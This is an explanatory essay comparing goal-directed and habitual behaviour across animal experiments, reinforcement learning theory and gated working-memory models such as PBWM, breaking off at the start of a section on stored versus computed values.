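# Goal-Directed Behaviour from Reward and Working Memory: Brain Models, Artificial Agents and Deployed Systems

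## Goal-directed and stimulus-driven behaviour, and how they are told apart

Behaviour is goal-directed when an agent, whether an animal, a person or a machine, produces it to bring about some result. It is stimulus-driven when the present input determines it, through a learned or built-in link from stimulus to response. Picking up a ringing phone can be either. Psychologists have argued about the difference for more than a century, mostly using evidence from rats, monkeys and people with brain injuries. Computer scientists joined the argument when they began to build programs that learn only from a numerical score of their own behaviour. Such a program might only react to what it perceives, or it might come to act for a goal that nothing in its present input signals. Researchers disagree about whether the score alone can produce this second kind of behaviour or whether the program's design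 must also contribute.

Part of the disagreement is over what "goal-directed" means. The term has two established senses in neuroscience, each with its own experiments, and an agent can pass the tests for one but fail those for the other.

### Keeping to a task

One sense of goal-directed behaviour is cognitive control, in which a task representation held in mind overrides a stronger response to the stimulus. Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, give the example of a pedestrian. In most of the world people look left without thinking before they step off the kerb, but in England they should look right. A visitor looks right only while she keeps in mind that she is in England. If she forgets, the kerb triggers her old response and she looks left. On Miller and Cohen's theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, sustains a pattern of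 activity that represents the task. This pattern biases competition between pathways elsewhere in the brain in favour of the weaker but appropriate one. The pattern is a form of working memory, which temporarily keeps selected information active and can change quickly without changing the weights, the connection strengths that store long-term learning in a brain or an artificial network.

On their account, each time the visitor looks right, the pathway from kerb to rightward glance grows stronger, until it works without the prefrontal cortex. After a year in London she may be reacting to the kerb as automatically as she did at home. A correct action in a test is therefore poor evidence of control unless something in the situation prompts a different one.

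In the Stroop task, the stimulus prompts a response that competes with the person's goal. The person sees a colour word in coloured ink, such as GREEN in red, and has to name the ink colour. Reading is the stronger response, so the experimenter measures how much slower and less accurate people become when the word and ink disagree. Littman, Keha and Kalanthroff (2019) explain in *Task Conflict and Task Control* that any word prompts reading, so reading competes with naming even when GREEN is printed in green. When control fails, responses to these matching items slow down, although the word should help. The flanker task uses the same principle with simpler material. The person reports which way the middle arrow in a row points, while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way.

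The delayed-response task isolates the other half of cognitive control, which is holding information in mind. The experimenter lets a monkey see which of two wells contains food, covers both, lowers a screen for some seconds, and then lets the monkey choose. The wells look the same when the monkey chooses. *The Prefrontal Cortex and Cognitive Control* (Miller, 2000) describes a harder variant, in which monkeys had to remember an object through a delay while other objects appeared that they also had to attend to. Prefrontal activity continued to reflect the remembered object, but activity in two visual regions further back, the inferior temporal and posterior parietal cortex, stopped reflecting it as soon as a distractor appeared.

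When prefrontal damage removes control, people become what Miller calls "stimulus-bound". They can learn to sort cards by colour, but when the experimenter changes the rule to shape without telling them, they keep going back to colour. Some patients could buy a loaf of bread but could not complete an errand made up of several such steps, because they wandered into unrelated shops.

Miller and Cohen also suggest where task representations come from, and much of the later modelling builds on this suggestion. Someone in an unfamiliar situation tries different actions. When one succeeds, a reinforcement signal strengthens the connections among the prefrontal neurons that were active during it, and between those neurons and others that represent the situation. Over many repetitions, reward would thus build the patterns of prefrontal activity that later override habit. In 2001 this was an outline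 of a mechanism, and nobody had shown that it could fully account for how task representations are learned.

### Acting for an outcome

The other sense comes from the study of animal learning, where an instrumental action is goal-directed if the agent chooses it because of the outcome it expects and the current value of that outcome. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, trace the idea to a disagreement between two early psychologists, Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman, about what a rat learns when it learns to press a lever for food. Thorndike thought that the food strengthens a link between the stimulus and the response but is not part of what the rat learns, while Tolman thought that the rat learns what pressing the lever leads to.

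The two accounts make different predictions, which Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) use in *Hierarchical Action Control* to define goal-directed action. They call an action goal-directed if it changes both when its causal link to the outcome changes and when the value of the outcome changes. Each condition has its own test.

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food. In a separate phase, the experimenter makes the food worthless, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by injecting it after a meal with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The rat then returns to the lever, and the experimenter counts presses without delivering any food. If presses still produced the food, the rat could learn during the test that pressing had become pointless, and Balleine and Dezfouli note that even heavily trained rats adjust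 quickly when this happens. Without deliveries, a rat that presses less must have combined two things it already knew, that the lever gives this food and that the food is no longer any good.

Contingency degradation tests whether an animal is sensitive to the causal link between its action and the reward. After the same kind of training, the experimenter also gives the reward when the animal has done nothing, so the action no longer affects the outcome. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal that has learned the causal link then acts less. Free food might make any animal less eager to work, so the marmoset experiments in *Controlling one's world* use two actions that earn two different juices. The marmosets counted as goal-directed if they performed an action less when the free juice was the one it earned than in sessions where the free juice left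 the causal link intact.

Rats behave as both Thorndike and Tolman expected, at different times. After a few sessions of training, they press a lever for food much less once the food has lost its value. After long training, they keep pressing. The action has become a habit, which the situation triggers whether or not the rat still wants the outcome. Goal-directed and habitual actions can occur within seconds of each other. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. The rats were later tested when full, and they kept pressing the lever but largely stopped pulling the chain.

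Although habits need a trigger, a response that depends on a trigger is not necessarily a habit. *Stimulus control of habits* reports rats that chose their response according to a signal but were still sensitive to devaluation of the outcome. The signal probably identified a particular pairing of response and outcome, which the rat then evaluated. Experiments therefore have to measure dependence on a stimulus separately from indifference to the outcome.

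An animal that stops pressing in these tests shows that it represents the outcome, but continued pressing is only the absence of an effect. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal that keeps pressing may be confused or forgetful, or may fail to connect what it believes about the lever with what it wants. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, raise the same difficulty for people who keep responding for devalued outcomes in a laboratory task, because their errors could come from weak goal-directed control or from unusually strong habit.

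### Passing one test and failing the other

Behaviour can meet either definition without meeting the other. A child who earns a sweet for every correctly named ink colour might go on naming inks without error long after sweets have begun to disgust her, only because the cards trigger the response. She would then show cognitive control but fail the outcome devaluation test. A rat with a single lever and four days of training may pass that test although it has had no competing response to override.

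Brain lesions in monkeys come close to producing both cases. In *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues (2009) trained monkeys on pairs of pictures, with one picture from a "persistent" category and one from a "sporadic" category. Four persistent choices in a row earned a pellet. A single sporadic choice then earned another, after which sporadic choices earned nothing until the monkey had made four more persistent choices in a row. A monkey needs 2.5 trials per reward if it plays perfectly and about 16 if it chooses at random. It has to follow a rule but, because every pellet is the same, need not think of any particular outcome.

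In the outcome devaluation test, the same monkeys learned that some pictures gave peanuts and others chocolate. They then ate as much as they wanted of one food and made thirty choices, each between a peanut picture and a chocolate picture. The experimenters did deliver food in this test, but each picture appeared only once in a session, so a monkey could not learn to avoid it during the session.

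Monkeys without the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, became disorganised in the rule task, making sporadic choices too early and then missing them when they were due. Yet they avoided the pictures that led to the food they were tired of, as healthy monkeys do. Monkeys without the orbital prefrontal cortex, above the eyes, followed the rule as well as before but were worse at adjusting to the devalued food. *Dorsolateral prefrontal lesions do not impair tests of scene learning and decision-making* reports that monkeys also pass outcome devaluation tests after damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region researchers most often connect with working memory.

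The evidence is good but limited. Baxter and colleagues had usable devaluation scores from only three monkeys with each lesion. The two sets of scores did not overlap, but a comparison of three against three can give nothing stronger than p = 0.05. The monkeys had also learned the rule task before surgery, whereas they first encountered devaluation afterwards. The rule task resembles the Stroop task at most loosely, since by the experimenters' account it places little load on working memory, and the failures did not look like a loss of inhibition. Still, the lesions establish fairly well that following a learned rule and tracking the value of an outcome can be impaired independently.

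### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the part of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward. The agent acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a probabilistic one, that maps what it has to go on to an action. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards normally counting for less:

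G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state.

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), begins from the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. This has worked well as an engineering principle. But if it were used to define "goal-directed", a device that earns its reward by approaching a light would qualify by definition, even though the two senses from neuroscience are meant to exclude such behaviour.

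Most of the brain models learn from the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received plus the value now expected and the value expected before:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the old state and s′ the new one. In an actor-critic system two components share this number. The critic predicts reward and supplies δ, which it uses to correct its own predictions. The actor selects actions, and it becomes more likely to repeat an action that δ followed with a positive value and less likely to repeat one that δ followed with a negative value. Neuroscientists took an interest because certain midbrain cells that release dopamine appear to signal something very similar. Miller summarises the recordings: the cells fire at an unexpected reward, then with experience at the cue that predicts it, and they fall below their normal rate when an expected reward fails to arrive.

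A model-free agent chooses by stored values or response tendencies, while a model-based agent chooses by predicting the consequences of its actions using an internal model of the world. Drummond and Niv compare the two when a familiar road home is closed. The model-based traveller deletes the road from her map and plans again. The model-free traveller has stored only one number for each turning, which sums everything that used to follow from it, so she cannot subtract the closed road's contribution. She has to drive there and find the road closed before that number changes. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues used this distinction to propose that goal-directed action in animals is model-based and habit is model-free. This proposal is influential, though Balleine and Dezfouli stress that nobody knows whether the brain contains an arbitrator that divides control between two such systems. The proposal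 also leaves a gap for artificial agents, because "model-free" can describe either the rule that trains a network or the way the trained network chooses. A model-free rule might in principle produce a network that predicts consequences internally.

From here on, "training by reward alone" means that a scalar score of the agent's behaviour is the only learning signal. The agent gets no target outputs, no demonstrations to imitate and no losses for predicting the next observation or word. It may have a critic, because a critic learns to predict only reward. Designers still choose the architecture, which may include a memory store and the machinery to operate it, and the training tasks, which may be one maze or many thousands of different ones. Two researchers can therefore both claim that "reward was enough" even though their choices gave their agents very different amounts of help.

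### A corridor and one stored bit

Finally, tasks differ in what the agent can perceive. A task is fully observable if the present observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, and partially observable if it does not. The best possible policy can be purely stimulus-driven in a fully observable task, but may not be in a partially observable one, as a small example shows.

A cue at the start of a corridor indicates left or right with equal probability. The agent walks to a junction that always looks the same, then turns left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct turn and 0 for a wrong one.

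Suppose that the policy depends only on the present observation. At the junction the agent turns left with some probability p. On the half of the runs where the cue said left, it is correct with probability p, and on the other half with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

and p has dropped out. Longer training cannot help, since every policy of this kind earns the same. The critic settles on a value of one half for the junction, and the prediction errors of plus and minus one half that follow each turn push the actor in one direction as often as in the other.

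One bit of memory solves this problem. The agent sets the bit at the cue, keeps it along the corridor and turns the way it indicates. The agent now chooses correctly every time, because the junction and the bit together give it all the information it needs.

That a perfect policy exists does not mean that reward will find it. Let w be the probability that the agent stores the bit that matches the cue, and q the probability that it turns the way the stored bit indicates. It turns correctly if it does both or neither, so its expected reward is

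wq + (1 − w)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(w − ½)(q − ½)

An untrained agent starts with w and q both near one half. Its expected reward is one half if it stores the cue perfectly but ignores the stored bit, or if it always obeys the bit but sets it at random. Improving either storage or use raises the expected reward only to the extent that the agent already does the other better than chance. The expected reward is 0.52 when w = q = 0.6 and 0.82 when w = q = 0.9. This is a small example of the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which earlier actions or memory updates deserve credit for a later reward.

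If training still succeeds, the example shows that the task requires memory, since no policy without it can beat chance, but not that the agent has a goal in the instrumental sense. Two rules account for everything the agent does at the junction: turn left when the bit is at left, and turn right when it is at right. Each rule links a situation to a response, as Thorndike described, except that part of the situation is now inside the agent. Neither rule includes the outcome at the end of the arm. Suppose the left arm leads to peanuts and the right arm to chocolate, and the agent eats its fill of peanuts before being run again with no food delivered. If it has only the two rules, it will follow the left cue as reliably as before, out of a habit triggered by memory. Another agent with the same single bit and the same perfect training record might also represent that the left arm leads to peanuts,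 and so lose interest in going there. This test, called outcome devaluation, can distinguish the two agents even though their training scores are identical.

The corridor also does not fully test cognitive control, because nothing at the junction draws the agent towards the wrong arm. A lamp over that arm would create a conflict if the agent had learned to approach the lamp in earlier training.

### Three positions

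One school in computational neuroscience holds that reward is enough to produce goal-directed behaviour once the agent has a working memory and learns to control its gates, which determine what enters the memory and when its contents affect behaviour. Others hold that reward alone produces only habits, however much the agent can remember. A third group holds that a recurrent network, one whose activity at each step feeds into the next, learns to plan if it is trained with reward on enough tasks, without any special design for memory. They disagree about whether reward can teach an agent what to remember, and whether the resulting agent changes its behaviour when the value of an outcome changes.

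## The case that reward and a gated working memory are enough

The view that reward is enough grew out of *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990), which used a small network to explain how people follow the weaker of two tendencies. The network performs the Stroop task of naming a word's ink colour, and a steady input representing the task biases the competition between its two pathways. This network did not learn from reward, but later modellers kept the idea of a task input and tried to show that reward could teach a network which task to keep in working memory and when to change it.

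### How a held task beats a stronger response

The network has one pathway for ink colours and another for words. In each pathway, input units feed intermediate units, and both pathways end at the same two response units, "red" and "green". Two more units represent the tasks of naming colours and reading words. Each task unit connects with equal strength to all the intermediate units in its own pathway, so it makes that pathway more responsive without indicating which response is correct.

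This works because a unit's activation a is a curved function of its total input n:

a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ⁿ)

The curve is steep around n = 0 and nearly flat when n is well below zero. Every intermediate unit has a negative bias that keeps it on the flat part, and the active task unit cancels this bias in its own pathway. When the task is to name the colour, the colour units rest at n = 0 and the word units at −4, the mildest value that Cohen and colleagues used. At the start of training, each stimulus pushes an intermediate unit up or down by 2. In the colour pathway, the unit's activation becomes 0.88 or 0.12, a difference of 0.76. In the word pathway, the same push gives 0.12 or 0.002, a difference of about 0.12. The word can therefore determine the response only if its pathway's onward connections are more than six times as strong as those of the colour pathway.

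Reading has stronger connections than colour naming because people have practised it more, and when someone names an ink colour, the part of the word's signal that gets through slows the response. Each response unit adds to a counter at a rate that depends on how far its activation is ahead of its rival's, and the network responds when a counter reaches a threshold. A conflicting word narrows the lead, so the counter takes longer to get there. Ink colour has almost no effect on reading, because the colour pathway is weak and, during reading, also unresponsive. The training set contained no conflicting stimuli, so the interference results from the relative strength of the pathways and not from practice with conflict.

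Two experiments that Cohen and colleagues discuss favour response strength over speed as the explanation. In one, the colour did not interfere with reading even when it appeared 400 milliseconds before the word. It should have if words interfere with colour naming only because people read faster than they name colours. In the other, people learned to use colour words as names for unfamiliar shapes. At first, ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, while the shapes had no effect on naming the ink. After 20 days of practice, the pattern had reversed. Whether colour naming is the stronger response therefore depends on the task it competes with, and how much an agent needs to hold its task in mind depends on what else it has practised.

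The network does not show that reward is enough, for two reasons. Cohen and colleagues trained it by backpropagation, which compares each output with the correct one and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. They also activated the task units by hand, assuming that another module had interpreted the instructions. The model shows what a task representation can do once it is active, but not how a network could find one.

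Miller and Cohen turned this mechanism into a general theory by placing the task units in the prefrontal cortex. Sustained activity there biases pathways for perception, memory retrieval and emotional evaluation as well as for action. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* offers some support for this breadth, reporting that researchers have applied a relabelled Stroop network to a remarkably wide range of phenomena. Miller and Cohen also listed what a brain region would need to fill this role. It must hold a pattern against distraction until the agent reaches its goal, but replace the pattern when circumstances change. It must exchange information with many other regions and be able to learn new goals. It must also do all this without a further controller behind it, since the theory would then have to explain how that controller works.

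### Why a memory needs a gate

Holding a pattern and replacing it make opposite demands on a network. Neurons can hold a pattern by exciting one another in a loop, so that their activity continues after the stimulus has gone. *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly) describes prefrontal cells that seem specialised for sustaining activity in this way. They have many switch-like NMDA receptors, which help keep an active cell active. When researchers blocked these receptors in monkeys, the sustained activity stopped and the animals did worse on a spatial memory task. But a loop strong enough to resist distractions will also resist new information that the network should store.

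A little arithmetic shows why no fixed compromise works. Suppose that at every step a memory takes a share g of its content from the new input and keeps the rest of what it had. If g is 0.5, an item enters at half strength, and after five more inputs less than 2% of it remains. If g is 0.1, the item fades more slowly, but it enters at only a tenth of its full strength. The way out is to let g change from one moment to the next:

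m(t+1) = g(t)x(t) + (1 − g(t))m(t)

where m is the content of memory, x is the current input, and g(t) is either 0 or 1. When g is 1, the gate is open and the input replaces the old content. When g is 0, the gate is closed and the memory stays exactly as it was. In the corridor task, where a cue at the start tells the agent which way to turn at the end, g should be 1 at the cue and 0 from then until the turn.

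Computer scientists had reached a similar solution in 1997 with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which learned gates multiply the signals that enter and leave a memory cell. Neither the equation nor the LSTM explains how a brain would set g, and that became the main problem for the biological models.

### Dopamine as the gating signal

In 2000 Todd Braver and Jonathan Cohen proposed that dopamine controls the gate. In their account, the burst of dopamine that signals a positive reward prediction error (δ) trains the actor and also briefly makes prefrontal activity easy to change, so that the current input can replace the old content. In the simplest version, the gate opens only when δ is clearly positive.

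The corridor shows why this is attractive. Suppose runs begin at moments the agent cannot predict, and it still turns at random. It wins half its runs, so the critic learns to raise its estimate from near zero to one half when either cue appears. This rise produces a positive prediction error, which opens the gate and lets the cue into memory. If we ignore discounting, the estimate stays at one half as the agent moves down the corridor, so the prediction error is zero and the gate stays closed. The agent therefore stores the cue reliably before it has learned how to use it. From then on, any improvement in how it uses the stored cue brings more reward.

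However, the same rule would let in distractions. If the agent had learned elsewhere that a lamp predicts food, a lamp in the corridor would open the gate and replace the cue. Hazy and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Dopamine cells all fire in much the same way, and their fibres reach the whole prefrontal cortex, so a burst of firing would probably make all of it changeable at once. An agent with this kind of gate could not replace one item while keeping another.

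### A separate gate for each part of memory

In 2006 Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank published a model that keeps dopamine as the teacher but gives the gating to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select movements. This is the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia working memory model, or PBWM. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006), in *Banishing the Homunculus*, explain that the model divides the prefrontal cortex into stripes, small groups of neurons that have many connections among themselves and few to other groups. Each stripe can hold its own item, and each has its own gate:

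mᵢ(t+1) = gᵢ(t)x(t) + (1 − gᵢ(t))mᵢ(t)

where i is the number of the stripe.

The gate is closed at rest. A part of the basal ganglia called the substantia nigra pars reticulata fires constantly and inhibits the thalamus, a relay station that would otherwise exchange excitation with the stripe. Go units in the striatum, the input side of the basal ganglia, open the gate by inhibiting the substantia nigra. This frees the thalamus, and excitation flows around the loop between thalamus and stripe. The excitation flips switch-like currents in the stripe's neurons, so that they take up the present input and then hold it. NoGo units in the striatum act through an additional inhibitory step, which strengthens the inhibition of the thalamus and keeps the gate closed.

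Many neuroscientists already thought that the basal ganglia release movements in this way. O'Reilly and Frank hypothesised that the loops through the more forward parts of the frontal cortex, whose anatomy is very similar to that of the motor loops, control updates to memory in the same way. On this view, updating memory is a kind of action, and the machinery that learns which movements bring reward can also learn which updates do.

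If the gate is closed by default, people should find closing it easier than opening it. Kessler and Verschooren (2025), in *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, examined this with a task in which people see a series of letters in red or blue frames. They compare each letter with the one in the most recent red frame, so they have to store letters in red frames and keep out letters in blue ones. They must open the gate when the frame changes from blue to red and close it when the frame changes back. In three earlier experiments with pauses of less than two seconds between letters, closing the gate slowed responses by 50 to 83 milliseconds more than opening it did, the opposite of the prediction. In three others with pauses of two seconds or more, opening and closing slowed responses about equally.

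Kessler and Verschooren varied the pause themselves and concluded that the extra response time comes from clearing memory, not from the gate. In their account, a letter that people respond to enters memory automatically for a short time, and on some trials they have to remove it. They also discuss an earlier study of Kessler's in which people only identified each letter. People remembering one letter responded faster when they had to store the new letter than when they had to keep it out. People remembering two letters, each belonging to one side of the screen, were slower when they had to store. Kessler and Verschooren therefore think that storing a single item needs no gate, but that changing which item belongs to which context does. The evidence is indirect because it comes from small differences in response time, and their first experiment had only 20 participants. If they are right,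 PBWM is wrong about how a single item enters memory, but its gates remain plausible for tasks in which several items have different roles, which are the tasks O'Reilly and Frank built it for.

### How a later reward trains an earlier gate

The model has to learn when to open the gates. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2013) describes PBWM as an actor-critic system. The basal ganglia are the actor, which opens or closes the gates. The critic is PVLV ("primary value, learned value"), a model of the dopamine system in which bursts and dips of dopamine represent positive and negative prediction errors.

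PVLV is a more biological version of the standard calculation, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). In a network with a memory, the states s and s′ include what the memory holds as well as what the agent perceives. Suppose that a stripe has just opened its gate. Without the biological detail, the effect of the error on that stripe is

ΔG = αδ and ΔN = −αδ

where G and N are the strengths of the connections that were driving its Go and NoGo units, and α is a small learning rate. After a burst, the gate is more likely to open the next time the agent is in the same situation. After a dip, it is less likely to.

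The difficulty is that the benefit of storing something comes later. When the agent stores a cue, nothing good has happened yet, and by the time the reward arrives the gate has long been closed. PBWM gets around this because the stored item is still active when the reward arrives. Suppose that the network stores the digit 1 by chance, holds it while several letters go by, and then earns a reward of 1. The critic can link the reward directly to the digit in memory. If its estimate for holding a 1 was zero and its learning rate is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.1. The next time the network stores a 1, the estimate jumps from 0 to 0.1 as soon as the digit enters memory. With γ close to 1, the prediction error at that moment is

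δ = 0 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.1

A small burst of dopamine occurs even though no reward has arrived, and it strengthens the Go connections that have just opened the gate. As the network receives more rewards, the burst at the moment of storage grows. The burst at the reward shrinks because the critic has learned to predict the reward.

PVLV does this work in two halves. The primary-value half compares the reward with the critic's prediction at the time the reward is due. The learned-value half responds to anything that has accompanied reward in the past, whether a stimulus or a newly stored item, as soon as it appears. A simpler learner that kept no trace of earlier events would have to pass the value back one step at a time through all the letters in between.

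Herd and colleagues apply this to a navigation task in which a simulated agent moves through a series of rooms, choosing left or right in each. Only the last rooms can contain a reward, and one of them contains it more reliably than the others. To learn the best route, the network has to keep a short record of its choices in the prefrontal layers, so that success or failure at the end can strengthen or weaken all of those choices. They call the model preliminary, and the task is much simpler than the problem-solving they hope to explain, but it does show that this memory can help with learning as well as performance.

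However, the gate learns to store an item only if storing it affects reward. If the network gets as much reward without the 1 in memory as with it, the critic's estimate does not change when the 1 is stored, and the gate learns nothing. The untrained agent in the corridor has the same problem, because it gains nothing from a bit that it ignores. PBWM's cortical connections also learn by association and from output errors, which helps somewhat because these signals are not reward. The gating models of Todd and colleagues (2008) and Lloyd and colleagues (2012) do not use such signals.

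### The 1-2-AX task step by step

The standard demonstration of PBWM is the 1-2-AX task. The participant sees one digit or letter at a time and presses a button after each. The correct button is the left one unless a target sequence has just finished. If the last digit was a 1, the target is an A followed by an X. If the last digit was a 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. A network can solve the task with one stripe for the digit and another for the letter:

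| Step | Stimulus | Gate that opens | Digit in memory | Letter in memory | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | digit | 1 | none | left |
| 2 | A | letter | 1 | A | left |
| 3 | X | none | 1 | A | **right** |
| 4 | B | letter | 1 | B | left |
| 5 | Y | none | 1 | B | left |
| 6 | 2 | digit | 2 | B | left |
| 7 | A | letter | 2 | A | left |
| 8 | X | none | 2 | A | left |
| 9 | B | letter | 2 | B | left |
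| 10 | Y | none | 2 | B | **right** |

At steps 3 and 8 the network receives the same X after the same A, but the correct responses are opposite. The two occurrences of Y, at steps 5 and 10, differ in the same way. The correct response depends on the digit as well as the previous letter, so the network must remember both, and any number of letters may separate the digit from the target.

The trace also shows why a single gate for the whole memory fails. At step 2 the network needs to store the A and keep the 1. If the gate opens, the A replaces the 1, and if it stays closed, the A never enters. Hazy and colleagues say that one of the basic demands on any working memory is to update some of its contents while protecting the rest.

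Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a network has solved the task. An agent that always presses the left button gets eight of these ten responses right. So does an agent that remembers letters but not digits, and presses the right button for every X after an A and every Y after a B. Trials where X follows A or Y follows B are more informative, because only an agent that uses the digit can get them all right.

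Old letters do no harm in this sequence because a new letter always replaces them in time, but they could in a freer sequence. If a Y came straight after the 2 at step 6, the B still in memory would make the Y look like a target. For a complete solution, the gates must therefore also learn when to clear the letter stripe.

Holding more items in working memory takes more gates, and reward has to train all of them. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, connect this with an old question about why people can hold so few things in mind. One view is that working memory has a fixed number of slots, and another is that it is a single resource, so that each additional item makes the memory of the others less precise. Soni and Frank's model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia has slots, but it can learn to store several items in the same population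 of neurons. It can then hold more items, but each is stored less precisely, as if they were sharing a resource. How far it does this depends on the task and on how reward has trained its gates. Soni and Frank report that the model's performance resembles that of people.

Soni and Frank also suggest, based on their simulations, that the limit on capacity is computational rather than anatomical. People may be able to hold only a few items because it is hard to learn to manage more, even if the cortex has room for them. The network adapted well only when its dopamine signals could vary over a wide enough range. Soni and Frank offer this dependence on dopamine as a new explanation for the working memory problems of people with Parkinson's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia. The explanation comes from a model and would need to be confirmed in patients. It follows naturally from PBWM, because if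 dopamine trains the gates, a fault in dopamine should affect what people learn to store as well as how well they hold it.

### Output gates and gates within gates

An agent may need to remember something long before it should act on it. The review by Hazy and colleagues illustrates this with an experiment in which a monkey looks at a central mark while a light flashes to one side. The monkey has to keep looking at the mark until it disappears, then look towards where the light was. Some prefrontal cells stay active throughout the delay, but the output cells that drive the eye movement fire only at the end, so something must keep the memory from triggering the movement too early.

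The later versions of PBWM have a second set of gates for this purpose. The network that Herd and colleagues describe has one prefrontal layer that maintains information and another that releases it, each with its own Go and NoGo units. If h(t) is the output gate, the signal that reaches the rest of the brain is

o(t) = h(t)m(t)

When h is 0, the item stays in memory without affecting behaviour, and when h is 1, the item biases the other pathways as the task units do in the Stroop network. In the 1-2-AX task, the digit affects the response only when an X or a Y appears, so a network with output gates could block its influence until then.

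Gates can also depend on what is already in memory. After a 1, only an A can begin a target, so a network that stored only what it needed would store A and ignore B. After a 2, it would do the reverse. The digit in one stripe would then help set the gate of the other. According to Hazy and colleagues, one requirement of the task is that the digit bias the memory system as well as the response. The arrangement is hierarchical because an item held for a long time controls how the agent treats items that come and go more quickly.

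Hierarchical gates can make learning much easier. Suppose an object has one of three shapes and one of three tilts, and the colour of its border determines whether the agent should respond to shape or tilt. Two border colours make 18 different stimuli, so an agent that learns each one separately needs 18 links from stimulus to response. An agent that uses the colour to choose which feature gets through its output gate needs only three links for shape, three for tilt and two settings of the gate. These eight also cover combinations it has never seen. Badre and Frank simulated the learning of hierarchical rules in 2012. The review by Hazy and colleagues includes this work in a long list of tasks that models of this kind can perform, along with the Stroop task, task switching and the N-back task, in which people say whether an item matches the one a few places earlier.

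### Control without an inner executive

O'Reilly and his colleagues claim more broadly that this machinery explains control without an inner executive. Earlier theories often included one. Alan Baddeley's influential account of working memory, for example, has stores that hold information and a separate "central executive" that directs them. Hazy and colleagues object that such an executive is a homunculus, a little person inside the head whose own intelligence needs explaining. If it decides what to remember by consulting its goals, we still have to explain how it acquired those goals and how it keeps them in mind, which is the original problem again.

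Hazy and colleagues call working memory and executive function "two sides of the same coin". They trace the idea of a separate executive partly to an analogy with computers, in which a central processor moves data in and out of passive storage. In the brain, the same tissue stores and processes information. On their account, long-term knowledge stays in the cortex, and working memory consists in keeping some of it active. A held item controls behaviour by biasing other regions, and the gates control which items the network holds. Past reward has set how strongly the gates respond to the present input and to the items already in memory, and no part of the circuit understands the task.

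The strongest argument that reward is enough is that it can teach an agent what to keep in working memory, so it need not teach a separate response to every situation. The agent can then respond differently to the same stimulus depending on what it remembers, as the 1-2-AX task requires. Hazy and colleagues report that PBWM reaches human-like performance "largely on its own" on difficult working memory tasks.

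The argument succeeds against the infinite regress. Connection strengths determine when a gate opens, so nobody has to open it, and a critic that only predicts reward can train those strengths. The claim that such gates can account for human control in general has less support. Much of the evidence comes from separate simulations of separate tasks, and in 2006 Hazy and colleagues said they were still working towards a single model that could perform many of them. The designers also built in the stripes and the gates, so reward had to teach the network how to use a memory but not produce one.

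People can also start the 1-2-AX task after hearing the rules once, while the basic model, PBWM, has to find them by trial and error. Herd and colleagues recognise this and add a model in which the hippocampus, which can store an event after a single exposure, memorises instructions and passes them to the prefrontal cortex step by step. In another of their models, the cortex proposes an intermediate state that would lead from the present situation to the goal. Both additions avoid a homunculus, since each part still does something simple, but they take the theory beyond a gated memory that learns only from reward.

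Like the agent with one stored bit in the corridor, a network can perform the 1-2-AX task perfectly without representing the outcome it earns. In 2014, O'Reilly's own group criticised reinforcement-learning models of dopamine for leaving out goals.

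## The case that reward alone builds habits

The opposing view comes from the study of animal learning. An agent that learns only from reward learns how good its actions have been, but not which outcomes they produce. Like the corridor agent with its two rules, it therefore cannot adjust its behaviour when it tires of peanuts. Working memory lets the agent store different estimates for situations that look the same, but these are still estimates of reward. On this view, PBWM's gates only let it form more elaborate habits.

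### What long training does to a rat

The main evidence comes from the psychologists Adams, Dickinson and Balleine, who found that rats' lever pressing changed from goal-directed to habitual as training went on. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reproduces data from an experiment that shows this change and an exception to it. Rats learned to press a lever or pull a chain for food, with either moderate or extensive training. Some of the extensively trained rats had one action that earned one food, while others had two actions that earned two different foods. All the rats then took an outcome devaluation test.

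After moderate training, rats responded much less for the devalued food. After extensive training with one action and one food, devaluation made no difference. But rats trained extensively on two actions and two foods still responded less for the devalued food. So long training does not always produce a habit, and an experimenter who uses a single lever is more likely to find one.

Actions that come just before the food also seem less likely to become habits. A rat that presses a lever must then put its head into a food tray, and this second action can stay sensitive to devaluation after long training. Daw and colleagues call this evidence less persuasive, because the effect in the data they show was significant only when the experimenters pooled the healthy rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

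Lesions give better evidence that two processes are involved. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, in the basal ganglia, learn to press fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. These rats can still learn to work for a reward, but they seem to have lost the ability to use what they know about the outcome.

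### Stored values and computed values

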